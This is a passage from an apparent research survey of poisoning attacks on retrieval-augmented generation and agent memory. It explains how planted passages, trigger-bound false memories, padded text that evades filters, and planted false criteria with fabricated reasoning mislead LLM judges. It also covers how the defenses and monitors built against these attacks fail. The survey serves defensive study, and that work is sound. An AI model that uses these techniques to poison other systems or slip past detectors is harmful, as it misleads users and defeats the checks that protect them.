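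It is unclear why the recursive model was resistant. Its single false passage was mixed with about 2,600 others instead of nine, so dilution may explain much of the result. The study also used only one model, one set of questions and an attack that was not adapted to the different designs.

Korn presents this as the first poisoning test of an agentic system, but Zou and colleagues had already tried PoisonedRAG on a simple agent that searched step by step. It succeeded 72% of the time on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS-MARCO. Those rates are well below the ones for plain RAG, so both studies suggest that poisoning works less often on agentic systems.

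### Voting on separate answers

RobustRAG, a defense from 2024, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, for example by a vote. In a vote, a false passage counts only once, however authoritative it sounds. It also can't discredit the other passages, because the model never reads them together.

Suppose the system retrieves five passages about Australia's first capital. Four lead to the answer "Melbourne", and the fifth is irrelevant. A planted passage for "Sydney" displaces one of the four, and Melbourne still wins by three votes to one. If two planted passages displace two of the four, the vote is tied. At worst, each planted passage takes a vote from the correct answer and adds one to a wrong answer. The correct answer is therefore safe if its original lead is more than twice the number of planted passages.

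Many questions have no such lead. Most of the queries that Zhang and colleagues examined had fewer than three relevant passages among the top five. If two passages support the correct answer and the other three are irrelevant, one planted passage that replaces a supporting one is enough to tie the vote.

Voting protects best against a single persuasive false passage and worst against several that agree, as in Li, Guo and Xu's experiment. Isolating passages from one another also makes it difficult to answer questions whose facts are spread across them. A consistency layer that extracts premises passage by passage could avoid that problem, because its solver can combine facts from different sources, but it would still be vulnerable to several false passages that agree.

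Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *PRA-RAG* that RobustRAG provides a theoretical guarantee but needs many model calls. Their alternative checks for agreement before the model answers. It forms every group of a fixed size from the retrieved passages and converts each group into a point in the embedding space. It then finds the group at the center of the smallest ball that contains more than half of the points. The model receives an average of that group's embeddings, weighted toward passages closer to the question. In a test on MS-MARCO with 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned, accuracy was 71% and the attack success rate was 1%.

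The method comes with a proof, but it needs more than half of the groups to be free of planted passages. This is stricter than requiring most passages to be genuine. With ten passages, the limits are as follows:

| Group size | All groups | Free of planted text, 1 planted | 2 planted | 3 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 36 | 28 | 21 |
| 3 | 120 | 84 | 56 | 35 |

Groups of two can tolerate two planted passages, since 28 is more than half of 45. Groups of three can tolerate only one.

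If this condition holds, an attack can move the result by an angle of at most 2R in the embedding space, where R is the radius of a ball that still contains most of the groups after the attacker has changed the allowed number of passages. Finding the exact ball takes too long, so in practice the bound is three times an estimated radius. Two embeddings can never be more than 180 degrees apart, so this bound is useless if the estimated radius is 60 degrees or more.

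The guarantee also applies to embeddings rather than answers. A passage that names Sydney as the first capital may have almost the same embedding as one that names Melbourne, so a small shift might change the answer. Tan and colleagues say that their method does not require planted and genuine passages to be strictly separable in this space, but their argument that the chosen center belongs to the genuine passages relies on a separability assumption. If the two kinds of passage are mixed, the proof may limit the size of the shift without protecting the answer.

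### Filtering out suspicious passages

Other defenses try to remove planted passages before the model answers. TrustRAG, from 2025, first groups the retrieved passages by similarity and removes those that look like copies of one message. It then uses the model's own knowledge to judge the rest. Tan and colleagues object that this second check is unreliable when the model knows little about the subject.

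*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) relies on similarity alone. In 896 of 900 cases where several planted passages supported the same false answer, the planted passages were closer to one another in the embedding space than to the genuine ones. The system retrieves ten passages instead of five, removes near-duplicates and sorts the rest into clusters. It scores each cluster of three or more passages by multiplying its relevance to the question, a measure of its size and its compactness, then deletes the cluster with the highest score.

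When the main version of PoisonedRAG planted five passages per question, the average attack success rate against GuardRAG across six models was 4.0% on HotpotQA, 0.8% on Natural Questions and 8.0% on MS-MARCO. GuardRAG also removed 3%, 6% and 10% of the genuine passages, respectively.

GuardRAG offers no protection against one or two planted passages, because it never deletes a cluster of fewer than three. CorruptRAG, AuthChain and ToxicRAG each need only one planted passage. If the genuine passages formed the only large cluster, GuardRAG could even delete them and leave the false one. A consistency layer treats close agreement between sources as support, while GuardRAG treats it as a sign of coordination, but agreement alone doesn't show whether the shared claim is true.

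*RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) first trains the retriever to rank known kinds of false passage lower, then filters the retrieved passages by their effect on the answer. The filter generates one answer from all the passages and another with each passage left out in turn. It gives a passage a high score if leaving it out changes the answer or makes the model more certain, and removes the passage with the highest score. With five passages, the model generates six answers for the filter and a final one from the remaining four passages.

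In tests on Natural Questions with 10% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate was 7.2% with the trained retriever alone. The filter reduced it to zero in every completed test. Kumar and colleagues generated the false passages for these tests themselves, and they name PoisonedRAG among the most important attacks to try next.

Leaving out one passage at a time may work poorly when several false passages agree. Suppose two planted passages name Sydney and one genuine passage names Melbourne, and the model answers "Sydney". If the filter leaves out either planted passage, the other may still produce the same answer, so neither looks influential. The method could also penalize a genuine passage that is the only source of the correct answer. Kumar and colleagues expect the certainty measure to help here, because removing a false passage should make the model less uncertain. But if the false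 passage has made the model confident in a wrong answer, the model might show no uncertainty even before the passage is removed.

### Why benchmark scores can mislead

A filter may also score well because the planted passages in its test are unusually easy to recognize. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) examined this problem in 21 published evaluations of RAG defenses. In eight, the planted passages verifiably contained the full question, as PoisonedRAG's do. In five others, they had a different giveaway, such as unusual length or repeated text. Two evaluations had neither kind of giveaway, and six gave too little information to tell. In one evaluation, a simple word count separated planted from genuine passages almost perfectly.

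A real attack may lack such clues. Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the opening question from PoisonedRAG's original passages, and in their setup the search still returned 93% of the passages for the intended question. In Zou and colleagues' own test on Natural Questions, only 48% reached the context without the question, so the question's importance for retrieval seems to depend on the setup. Even then, the attack succeeded 69% of the time.

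Kumar and Sahaym tested an older, unrelated filter, also named RAGuard, which checks for passages with unusual wording or an unusual similarity to the question. The deletion raised the share of planted passages it missed from 19.1% to 76.3%.

The paper's title refers to the difference between ranking passages by suspicion and deciding which to block. Researchers often measure ranking by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen planted passage gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect filter scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Suppose a filter blocks everything above 0.5 on its suspicion scale, and the scores change when the attacker edits the planted passages:

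| | Planted passages | Genuine passages | AUROC | Planted passages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 1.0 | 2 of 2 |
| After editing | 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 of 2 |

The ranking is still perfect, but the filter no longer blocks anything. Kumar and Sahaym observed something similar with their own filter. They padded false medical passages with shuffled words to match the length of the genuine ones. The filter's AUROC was still 0.953, but the share of planted passages it missed rose from zero to 98.6%. The same padding raised the miss rate of TrustRAG's similarity stage from zero to 82.7%.

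Moving the threshold can partly fix the problem. When Kumar and Sahaym set their filter to block 5% of genuine passages, it missed 32.1% of the padded ones. But an operator would have to know that the threshold needed changing, and a high AUROC doesn't show that. Moving the threshold helps less when an edit also worsens the ranking. Deleting the question did this, lowering the older RAGuard's AUROC from 0.953 to 0.758.

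Kumar and Sahaym used the presence of the question and the difference in length to predict how well filters would score. Their predictions were broadly correct across four collections but got the direction wrong in 40 of 90 individual comparisons. An attacker who knew how their own filter worked got 97.7% of planted passages past it, and they do not recommend it as a defense.

A filter that blocks more planted passages is no improvement if it also removes too many genuine ones, and 12 of the 21 evaluations did not report how many genuine passages their chosen setting removed. In Kumar and Sahaym's own tests, TrustRAG's similarity stage removed 24.4% of genuine passages, and their version of ReliabilityRAG's contradiction check removed 42.0%. In a consistency layer, each genuine passage removed could reduce support for a correct answer, so fewer planted premises would be enough to overturn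 it.

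## False facts in long-term memory

A false passage in a document collection can change an answer only while searches still find it. Agents, language models that act through tools such as email and web browsers, often also have long-term memory. If an agent copies a claim from a web page into memory, the claim can affect answers in later sessions even if the page no longer exists.

### From web page to memory

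*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides this process into writing, retrieval and use. During or after a session, a language model selects what seems worth keeping and usually rewrites it as short entries. When the user later asks a new question, a search finds the entries that best match it, much as RAG finds passages, and the agent answers with those entries in its context. A planted claim fails if the model leaves it out of the entries, the search misses it or the agent disregards it.

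Saving a claim to memory can also make it look more reliable than it was. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, a casual remark that someone named Alice was now an administrator. In all ten attempts, both products turned the hearsay into a plain statement about Alice's clearance. A store that saved the original wording kept its hedge.

Kwon then put the false claim directly into the prompts of five models that decided access requests. When the claim was stated flatly, each model wrongly approved 81% of the requests. Attributing it to an ordinary user made a large difference for only one model. Adding "probably" cut wrong approvals to between 0% and 40%. The scenarios were small and hand-built, but they suggest that a memory writer can remove the words that would make a model cautious. A consistency layer that weighs premises by the model's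 confidence would presumably give the rewritten entry more weight than the original remark.

### How one falsehood becomes several

Suppose an aquarium keeper's AI assistant has a memory and a consistency layer. The model assigns a weight of 0.9 to the correct belief that coral is an animal. The first two memories below each have a weight of 0.5, and strong rules make each one contradict that belief.

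| Session | What happens | New memory | Total weight against "coral is an animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant reads a planted comment | Coral has cell walls | 0.5 |
| 2 | The user asks how to dissolve dead coral, and the assistant reasons from the first memory | An enzyme that digests cell walls dissolves coral | 1.0 |
| 3 | The user asks whether coral is an animal, and the solver rejects the correct answer | Coral is not an animal | 1.0 before the new memory |
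| 4 | The user asks about import papers | The coral needs no animal permit | not recalculated |

The attacker planted only one sentence, and that claim was too weak to overturn the belief on its own. The second memory is only a consequence of the first, but the solver counts it as separate evidence, just as it does with restatements of one claim.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) uses "propagation" for a stored error's influence on later behavior and "reproduction" for cases where that influence enters a new stored entry. Sessions 2 to 4 all involve reproduction. A stored error can also keep the agent from finding evidence against it. In an example from *Belief Memory* (2026), an agent records after several timeouts that an online service failed, then avoids the service and so never learns that it works again.

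Errors can also return through the conversation, because a user may take a wrong answer for granted in the next question. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into 144 conversations to compare this route with memory. Errors that entered through memory had longer-lasting effects. Correcting only the affected questions reduced the remaining error by 27.5%, correcting only the memory reduced it by 70.2%, and correcting both reduced it by 98.3%. Some errors disappeared from ordinary replies but came back when the researchers asked about the fact directly.

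### How many attacks survive each stage

Zang and colleagues tested seven attacks on twelve combinations of agent software and memory system, all running GPT-5.4. Each memory held 1,000 genuine entries, including the correct answers to the test questions. The planted text was one of three items a tool returned to the agent. Their own attack, PipePoison, tests drafts on the attacker's copy of such a system and revises whichever stage is limiting the draft's success.

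Writing counted as successful if the stored entry preserved the attacker's goal. Retrieval counted as successful if any entry derived from the planted text appeared among the top five, even if the writer had removed the harmful part. The use rate is the share of all attempts in which the agent's behavior met the attacker's goal. The last column is the use rate divided by the writing rate.

| Attack | Written | Retrieved | Used | Used, as a share of written |
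|---|---|---|---|---|
| PipePoison | 76.1% | 94.2% | 73.4% | 96% |
| MemMorph | 63.0% | 85.8% | 54.3% | 86% |
| MINJA, adapted | 58.3% | 87.6% | 48.2% | 83% |
| Sleeper | 40.6% | 80.5% | 35.7% | 88% |
| GhostWriter | 41.8% | 75.8% | 32.0% | 77% |
| ER-MIA, adapted | 38.0% | 71.2% | 29.0% | 76% |
| Zombie | 23.1% | 61.4% | 18.7% | 81% |

Without planted text, the agents met the attacker's goal in 0.35% of cases. Most failed attacks failed at the writing stage. In the MINJA attempts, the writer preserved the attacker's goal only 58.3% of the time, which explains most of the gap between MINJA's high retrieval and much lower use. Zang and colleagues instead cite that gap as evidence that agents often disregard what they retrieve.

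The stages also interfere with one another. In four earlier attacks, changes meant to help retrieval lowered the writing rate from 59.4% to 47.3%. The retrieval rate was 93.1% when the researchers placed the original text directly in memory, but 77.9% when the writer processed it first. PipePoison still succeeded in 58% to 74% of attempts on configurations the attacker had not prepared for.

### What agents agree to store

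Besides saving on instruction, under a standing policy or when condensing a long session, an agent can turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. Dash and colleagues count these as four ways of writing to memory. An instruction to save something need not come from the user, because the agent may follow one that it finds on a web page. They trace the danger to nine weaknesses:

| Level | Weaknesses |
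|---|---|
| Model | Confuses instructions with data. Loses track of which source a statement came from |
| Prompt | Gives vague rules about what to save. Lets summaries treat all sources alike |
| System | Saves entries without a check. Mixes all sources in one context. Lets outsiders trigger a summary by supplying enough text. Saves new procedures without a check. Reinforces bad procedures each time they run |

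Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases in six attack classes. They ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, with the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. In MPBench, "attack success rate" means that the attacker's content reached memory. A separate figure gives the share of those entries that influenced a later session. Multiplying the two gives the share of all attempts that did both:

| Attack class | OpenClaw, written | OpenClaw, written and influential | HERMES, written | HERMES, written and influential |
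|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember something | 18.3% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 36.8% |
| Command that waits for a common reply from the user | 67.9% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 70.5% |
| Repetition that makes a claim seem important in a summary | 45.1% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 59.5% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.3% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 27.2% |
| Invented record of a past success | 31.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| Planted procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 36.0% |

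Plausible false facts succeeded about 50 times as often on HERMES as on OpenClaw. Both used the same model, so the difference probably comes from their design. HERMES has a looser saving policy and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw saves less and searches its memory only when the agent calls a search tool.

Two earlier attacks relied on easier ways of writing to memory. AgentPoison (2024) assumed that the attacker could add entries directly. MINJA (2025) planted them through conversation with an agent, which affects other people only if users share a memory. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) retested both attacks on personal, medical and financial agents. When the system stored text word for word, AgentPoison succeeded on 43% to 72% of the target questions and MINJA on 6% to 45%. With Mem0, which extracts and rewrites facts,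 AgentPoison succeeded on at most 2% and MINJA on 3% to 14%.

MemPoison gets around the rewriting by binding a false claim to a name-like trigger phrase in one coherent statement, so the writer tends to keep the two together. When a later question contains the trigger, the search returns the false memory. With one planted entry among 2,000 genuine ones, the attack succeeded 77% to 95% of the time across A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0. Without the trigger, the systems still stored the false content in at least 87% of attempts, but it never ranked first for the test questions.

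A model may be better at refusing to save a suspicious claim than at doubting one already in memory. MemPoison succeeded 88% of the time when Claude Opus 4.6 only answered from stored memories, but the rate was 12% when the model also decided what HERMES should save. This comparison is only suggestive because the two tests used different memory systems. The attack success rate was also still between 71% and 100% for six other models in the HERMES test.

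### Retrieval and spread over many sessions

Storing more genuine memories gives some protection, but PipePoison still succeeded in 59–69% of attempts with 3,000 genuine entries. Retrieving one memory instead of five lowered its success from 67–73% to 34–39%, though an agent that retrieves only one memory may miss facts it needs.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that follows a planted instruction through sequences of 3 to 60 tasks. It has 155 sequences in office work, travel, banking and workplace chat. The table gives results for GPT-5.6-Luna on sequences within one of these areas, first with ordinary planted text and then with text that another model had refined for the particular memory system. "Later copies" are entries the agent wrote or changed after the session in which it first read the planted text.

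| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved planted content | Later tasks where the agent did what the attacker wanted | Retrievals that included later copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 89.8% → 93.4% | 21.0% → 44.0% | 39.7% → 62.8% |
| Memora | 86.2% → 92.8% | 20.4% → 29.8% | 37.7% → 52.3% |
| Letta | 64.9% → 72.2% | 15.3% → 46.3% | 22.7% → 53.5% |
| Mem0 | 56.7% → 71.7% | 7.9% → 21.0% | 21.9% → 46.1% |
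| Graphiti | 33.4% → 30.6% | 7.8% → 9.3% | 18.2% → 37.3% |

The last column shows that, with refined text, later copies were present in more than a third of retrievals in every system. Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries carrying the same instruction can make it look like an established requirement. Graphiti did best partly because its search returns relations between people and things. In one run, the store contained the complete planted text, but the search results left it out.

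The effect was much smaller in a harder setting, where tasks came from all four areas and memory already held about 50 earlier conversations. The agent did what the attacker wanted in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and in none with Letta. But the chance of this happening at least once grows over a long sequence of tasks, and with Memora it did in 45% of runs.

### False facts compared with planted instructions

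A false fact matters more than an instruction for a consistency layer, because the layer can use the fact as a premise. MemoryDojo tested instructions. The copies it counted show that planted content spreads, but not that agents draw new false conclusions from it. MPBench includes false facts, but counts success by whether the agent adopted the behavior the facts were meant to cause, such as entering a password on a fake sign-in page. MemPoison is more relevant because many of its planted entries change the answer to a question.

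*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested GhostWriter, an attack that reaches an office assistant through emails and calendar invitations. It compared two versions of each message, one that gave orders and one that described false facts or made polite requests. Across 16 scenarios, five memory agents and four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agents stored about 98% of the planted messages and acted on about 60%. Zang and colleagues measured a much lower storage rate for GhostWriter, 41.8%, so these figures depend heavily on the test.

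Torres and colleagues then used a method called PromptArmor to have GPT-5.4-mini look for prompt injections. The model detected 85% of the orders but only 6% of the descriptive messages. Another detector, DataFilter, found none of either kind.

Dash and colleagues found a similar but smaller gap in four prompt-injection defenses. They call an attack strong-signal if its text has recognizable features, such as a command or heavy repetition, and weak-signal if it looks like ordinary information.

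| Defense | Strong-signal attacks detected | Weak-signal attacks detected | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |
| CommandSans | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| PromptArmor | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |

DataFilter flagged harmless text more often than attacks. Training PIGuard on memory attacks raised its overall detection rate from 38.3% to 47.7%, but raised its false alarm rate from 0.3% to 5.3%. Adapting PromptArmor made it slightly worse. These defenses catch some attacks, but they are weakest on the statements most likely to become planted premises.

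None of these studies included a weighted solver. The closest any came to testing a consistency check was Zang and colleagues' test of a defense they call conflict resolution, which finds and merges inconsistent memories. It reduced PipePoison's success rate from 67–73% to 41–48%, more than any of the seven other defenses they tried. The memory store contained the correct answers, so the check could compare the planted claim with them. It would have less to compare on a subject the memory had never covered.

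### Defenses and what they cost

Zang and colleagues ran each defense against an attacker who did not know about it:

| Defense | Attempts that still succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 67–73% |
| Llama Guard, a safety filter, on tool results | 59–63% |
| GPT-5.4 screening tool results for memory attacks | 51–57% |
| Prompt telling the agent to distrust its memories | 53–61% |
| A-MemGuard, which compares several lines of reasoning | 51–57% |
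| Source labels that mark memories from tools as untrusted | 51–56% |
| Conflict resolution | 41–48% |
| Lower ranking for old memories, after 100 sessions on related subjects | 49–59% |

The eighth defense, a filter for statistically unusual text, had little effect. These tests measured attack success but not how much the defenses hurt ordinary use. Other studies measured that for several similar methods.

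Kwon marked a false Mem0 entry as unverified, which reduced wrong approvals from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. But when the memory was correct, the same kind of label made models refer up to 74% of requests to a person unnecessarily. An explicit instruction not to trust the memory stopped all wrong approvals in the access test, but the models then referred every request, including the legitimate ones. All three models tested with a reliable staff directory decided every request correctly.

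Screening by wording also lowers accuracy. When Wang, Yang and colleagues tightened a filter for unusual text, the MemPoison attack's success rate fell from 88% to 40%, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 86% to 71%. Rewording every entry and question still let the attack succeed 77% to 89% of the time. Accuracy with this defense was 76% to 82%, compared with 84% to 96% in the main tests of MemPoison without it.

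Torres and colleagues got a better trade-off by limiting what the agent may store. In their defense, AM-Sentry, a model scores each proposed memory and fixed formulas then decide whether to admit it. The strictest policy cut the share of planted messages stored to an average of 15% with three of the four models, but the small Llama 3.1 8B still admitted 77%. A second check at retrieval lowered overall attack success to below 12% for the three stronger models and to 20% for Llama. With A-Mem, the strictest policy or the retrieval check typically lowered the score for matching reference answers by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. These results are for attackers who had not adapted to the defense.

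AM-Sentry's formulas suggest weaker protection against planted facts. The middle policy calculates risk by multiplying a score for the type of memory by a score for how doubtful its source is. An instruction has a type score of 1.0, but a fact has 0, so a fact's risk is zero whatever its source. The policy also requires a usefulness score above 0.4, calculated as 0.6 times future usefulness plus 0.4 times trust. A false fact that the judge considers essential scores 0.6 even with no trust, so the policy stores it.

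The strictest policy includes a check for contradictions with other memories, but that check changes the final score by at most 0.1, and the pass mark is only 0.4. The policy mainly relies on rejecting anything that could make the agent do harm, and a false statement about coral might look harmless. The retrieval check is more useful here because it drops memories that contradict trusted information.

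Checking a memory against its source would not catch a planted claim, as in the swallow example, but it can catch a writer that invents or distorts facts. In *MemTxn*, Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the source of each proposed memory supported it. Their system accepted all 60 supported entries and rejected all 179 unsupported ones. Such checks can also reject valid memories, because a memory may rest on several conversations but cite only some of them (*Memory Is a Derivation*, 2026).

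### Recomputing after a deletion

If the aquarium keeper discovers the planted comment and deletes "coral has cell walls", three false memories remain. The system first has to find every entry that depended on the deleted one, directly or through other entries, and stop using those entries. It can then rebuild them in order, using only the remaining support.

The memory about the enzyme has no other support, so it is deleted. The solver must then run again, and it restores "coral is an animal" because no weight is left against it. The assistant also has to answer the permit question again. If the model read any of the false memories before stating its confidence in a belief, the system should measure that confidence again. An entry with independent support can stay, but without any weight that came from the deleted claim.

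MemoRepair, a system built by Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), withdraws dependent entries in this way, rebuilds what it can and tests the results before using them. After a deletion, correction or software change, six existing memory systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected entries available. MemoRepair left none, as its design ensures when there is a complete record of which entries came from which. It restored only 5% to 45% of the entries it might have repaired, but most of this loss was unavoidable, since even attempting every possible repair restored no more than 49%.

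Agents rarely have such a record, so Tether, a system described in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), has the memory writer note what each conclusion depends on when saving it. In tests, an agent had to decide whether to publish software and other items after something they depended on, such as a signing key, had failed. With an ordinary memory, the agent published 62% of the items it should have held back. With Tether, it published 0.3% of them and needed 37% fewer checks than verifying everything would have required. Discarding every stored verdict after any failure was equally safe but required 32% more checks than Tether. When users mentioned the dependencies in a different session from the verdicts, Tether missed some links and the error rate rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%.

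Summaries make this harder because condensing memories may destroy the links that a later deletion would need to follow, as *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes. Deleting only a conclusion isn't enough either, because the agent may derive it again. In a case from *MemCut* (2026), a user asks an assistant to forget a fact that follows from four linked statements, each supported by two pieces of evidence. The assistant can still derive the fact until both pieces of evidence for at least one statement are gone. Similarly, if the aquarium keeper deleted only "coral is not an animal", the first two memories would still outweigh the correct answer by 1.0 to 0.9, and the solver would reject that answer again the next time someone asked.

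## Planted rules that change how a model judges

In many systems, the language model reads the material, applies the rules and gives the verdict itself, without a solver. It might filter email, for example, or decide whether an expense claim follows company policy. Someone who plants a rule in the material can change the verdict, and a planted rule can do more than a planted fact.

A planted rule can affect more answers than a planted fact. In the whale example, the fact about fins concerned only whales, but the rule that no animal with fins is a mammal also counts against dolphins and porpoises being mammals. An attacker who relies on facts needs a false statement about each subject, whereas a planted rule can combine with true statements to produce false conclusions for as long as it stays in the context or in memory.

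Rules are also harder to check. You can look up whether coral has cell walls in an encyclopedia, but each organization decides what counts as spam or a valid expense, and sometimes changes the definition. A false notice of such a change may not contradict any fact about the world. BeliefBank's designers could at least choose how much a rule counted, whereas nobody sets a weight for a rule that a model reads in its context.

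### A false criterion in the data

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues tested planted rules of this kind in *Reasoning Hijacking*, the source of the earlier example about spam and active links. The three tasks were deciding whether an email was spam, whether a comment was toxic and whether a film review was negative. The test sets held 1,000 emails, 1,000 comments and 2,000 reviews, each split evenly between the two labels. The developer's instruction stayed the same, and the attacker could only add text to the end of the email, comment or review.

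The attack starts from reasonable criteria. A model lists its reasons for the correct label on many examples, and software groups these into a short list of typical reasons. The attacker then picks criteria that the target example does not meet. Suppose a spam email advertises pills in a calm tone. Urgent language is a common sign of spam, but the planted text falsely makes it a requirement, so the email counts as harmless.

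The success rate was the share of inputs that the model labelled correctly without the attack and wrongly with it. In the main test, Qwen3-30B wrote the planted text and the much smaller Qwen3-4B judged the inputs. On spam, the attack's success rate was 92.7%. Adding a warning that malicious users might try to change the instruction reduced this to 86.9%. With two other defensive wordings, the rate was 92.4% for a reminder not to obey commands in the email and 94.2% for repeating the task after the email.

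These defenses worked better against attacks that tried to replace the task. With the same warning, the success rate of an attack that told Qwen3-4B to ignore its instructions fell from 100% to 64.2% on spam. On film reviews with Gemma-3-27B, it fell from 100% to 1.6%. False criteria succeeded more than 93% of the time with Gemma in every task and under every defense. An attack that led the model gradually toward a new instruction was more effective than false criteria against Qwen3-4B, with a 100% success rate throughout, but it needed twice as much text, and its success rate fell as low as 45.6% with Gemma.

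Liu and colleagues also had the three models already named, plus Mistral-3.2-24B and GPT-OSS-20B, take turns as attacker and judge. Each judge had at least one task on which some attacker succeeded more than 80% of the time. But GPT-OSS-20B was unusually resistant on toxic comments, and Qwen3-30B on reviews, so results on one task are a poor guide to results on another. The attacker did not need to know what kind of email the system normally handled. With Gemma, criteria taken from 1,000 invented emails succeeded 97.9% of the time on real ones, slightly more than criteria taken from the real collection.

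Across the 15 combinations of judge and task, the models tended to be more vulnerable where they were normally more accurate (a correlation of 0.616). Liu and colleagues suggest that models get easy tasks right by relying on shortcuts, which an attacker can replace with a different shortcut. The evidence is only suggestive, because there are so few combinations and several come from each model.

### The rule and the fabricated reasoning

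The planted text contained more than a criterion. It also included fabricated reasoning that checked the input against the criterion and stated the wrong label as its conclusion. A model could have copied that conclusion without adopting the rule. Liu and colleagues therefore tested versions with parts changed or removed. Each cell gives the success rate without defenses, first for Qwen3-4B and then for Gemma-3-27B:

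| Planted text | Toxic comments | Negative reviews | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two criteria the input fails, with reasoning | 89.9%, 93.7% | 78.2%, 93.9% | 92.7%, 96.1% |
| One criterion the input fails, with reasoning | 86.6%, 91.9% | 91.4%, 93.2% | 90.3%, 96.1% |
| Two random criteria, with reasoning | 68.5%, 70.7% | 42.1%, 75.5% | 89.7%, 89.9% |
| Two criteria the input fails, without reasoning | 61.6%, 54.8% | 35.3%, 58.2% | 59.2%, 45.5% |

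The bottom row best measures the effect of a planted rule alone. The rule reversed between 35% and 62% of correct judgments, and the fabricated reasoning added another 28 to 51 percentage points. No version kept the false conclusion while dropping the criteria, so some of that increase may come simply from telling the model the wrong answer. A second criterion usually made little difference. The paper describes a single criterion as typically a little weaker, but on reviews, one criterion misled Qwen3-4B more easily than two did.

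A persuasive argument in the same text would not affect a solver's result unless formalization turned the argument's steps into extra premises. But once a false criterion has enough weight, a solver applies it every time, while these models applied it in roughly half of cases.

Models can also fail to follow a changed criterion that comes from a legitimate source. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the scoring criteria for 1,000 health conversations and left everything else the same. Every verdict should have reversed, but only 16.8% did with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. A reversed medical standard may conflict with a model's training more sharply than a narrow definition of spam does. Whether a planted rule succeeds probably depends a good deal on how plausible it is.

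### Still following the developer's instructions

To test whether the model had abandoned its spam task, Liu and colleagues gave Gemma-3-27B one of four additional instructions, which were to add extra text, do a second task, use numbers instead of the usual labels, or answer in the JSON data format. With false criteria in the email, the model followed the second-task instruction 76% of the time and each of the others 98% of the time, compared with 69% and 100% without an attack. Under six attacks that tried to change the task, compliance never exceeded 49%. A monitor that checks whether the model is doing its assigned task would therefore detect almost nothing when an attacker plants false criteria.

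### Training models to ignore instructions in data

Two well-known defenses train the model to obey the developer's instruction and disregard any instruction in the data. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) combines this training with a program that uses reserved markers to separate the instruction from the data in the model's input. The program also deletes any copies of those markers from the data, so an attacker can't forge the boundary.

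Half of StruQ's training examples were ordinary. In most of the others, the researchers took an instruction from an unrelated example and added it to the data, sometimes after a fake reply that made the original task look finished. They always trained the model to answer the genuine instruction. Handwritten attacks then succeeded at most 2% of the time. The strongest automated attack, which uses the model's internal calculations to search for effective text, succeeded 58% of the time on a Llama model, down from 97%.

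Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argued that a model should also learn which answer to avoid. Suppose the instruction is to write a Python function that tests whether a number is prime, and the data also asks whether dinosaurs exist. Answer a is the function, and answer b is that dinosaurs are extinct. For such an input x, training minimizes

−log σ(β log [p(a | x) / p₀(a | x)] − β log [p(b | x) / p₀(b | x)])

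Here p is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and p₀ is that probability before this training. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the comparison. The loss falls as a becomes more likely and b less likely, relative to the starting model. On two models, the strongest automated attacks succeeded 1% and 8% of the time, compared with 27% and 45% for StruQ.

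Both methods train on injected text that asks for a different task, with a different answer. A false criterion asks for no other task. "Spam" and "not spam" are both answers to the developer's question, so the training examples give the model little reason to prefer one. It also can't ignore the data, because the email is what it has to judge. Liu and colleagues measured how often attacks still succeeded against each defense:

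| Task | False criteria against StruQ | Best other attack against StruQ | False criteria against SecAlign | Best other attack against SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 47.3% | 18.1% | 15.2% | 15.4% |
| Negative reviews | 56.1% | 11.0% | 22.8% | 3.7% |
| Spam | 58.9% | 39.6% | 55.3% | 84.8% |

False criteria did far better than any other attack against StruQ. Against SecAlign, their success rates were fairly low on comments and reviews, and another attack did better on spam. The low rates may mean that SecAlign's training teaches some general caution about text in the data. The table doesn't show how much protection the training gave, because it doesn't include rates for the same underlying models without the defenses.

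*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) criticizes both methods for not checking whether the model's next action serves the user's task. Such a check could stop an assistant from obeying an email that tells it to delete a file. It would be less useful against a false criterion for identifying spam, because marking an email as safe is a normal result of spam filtering.

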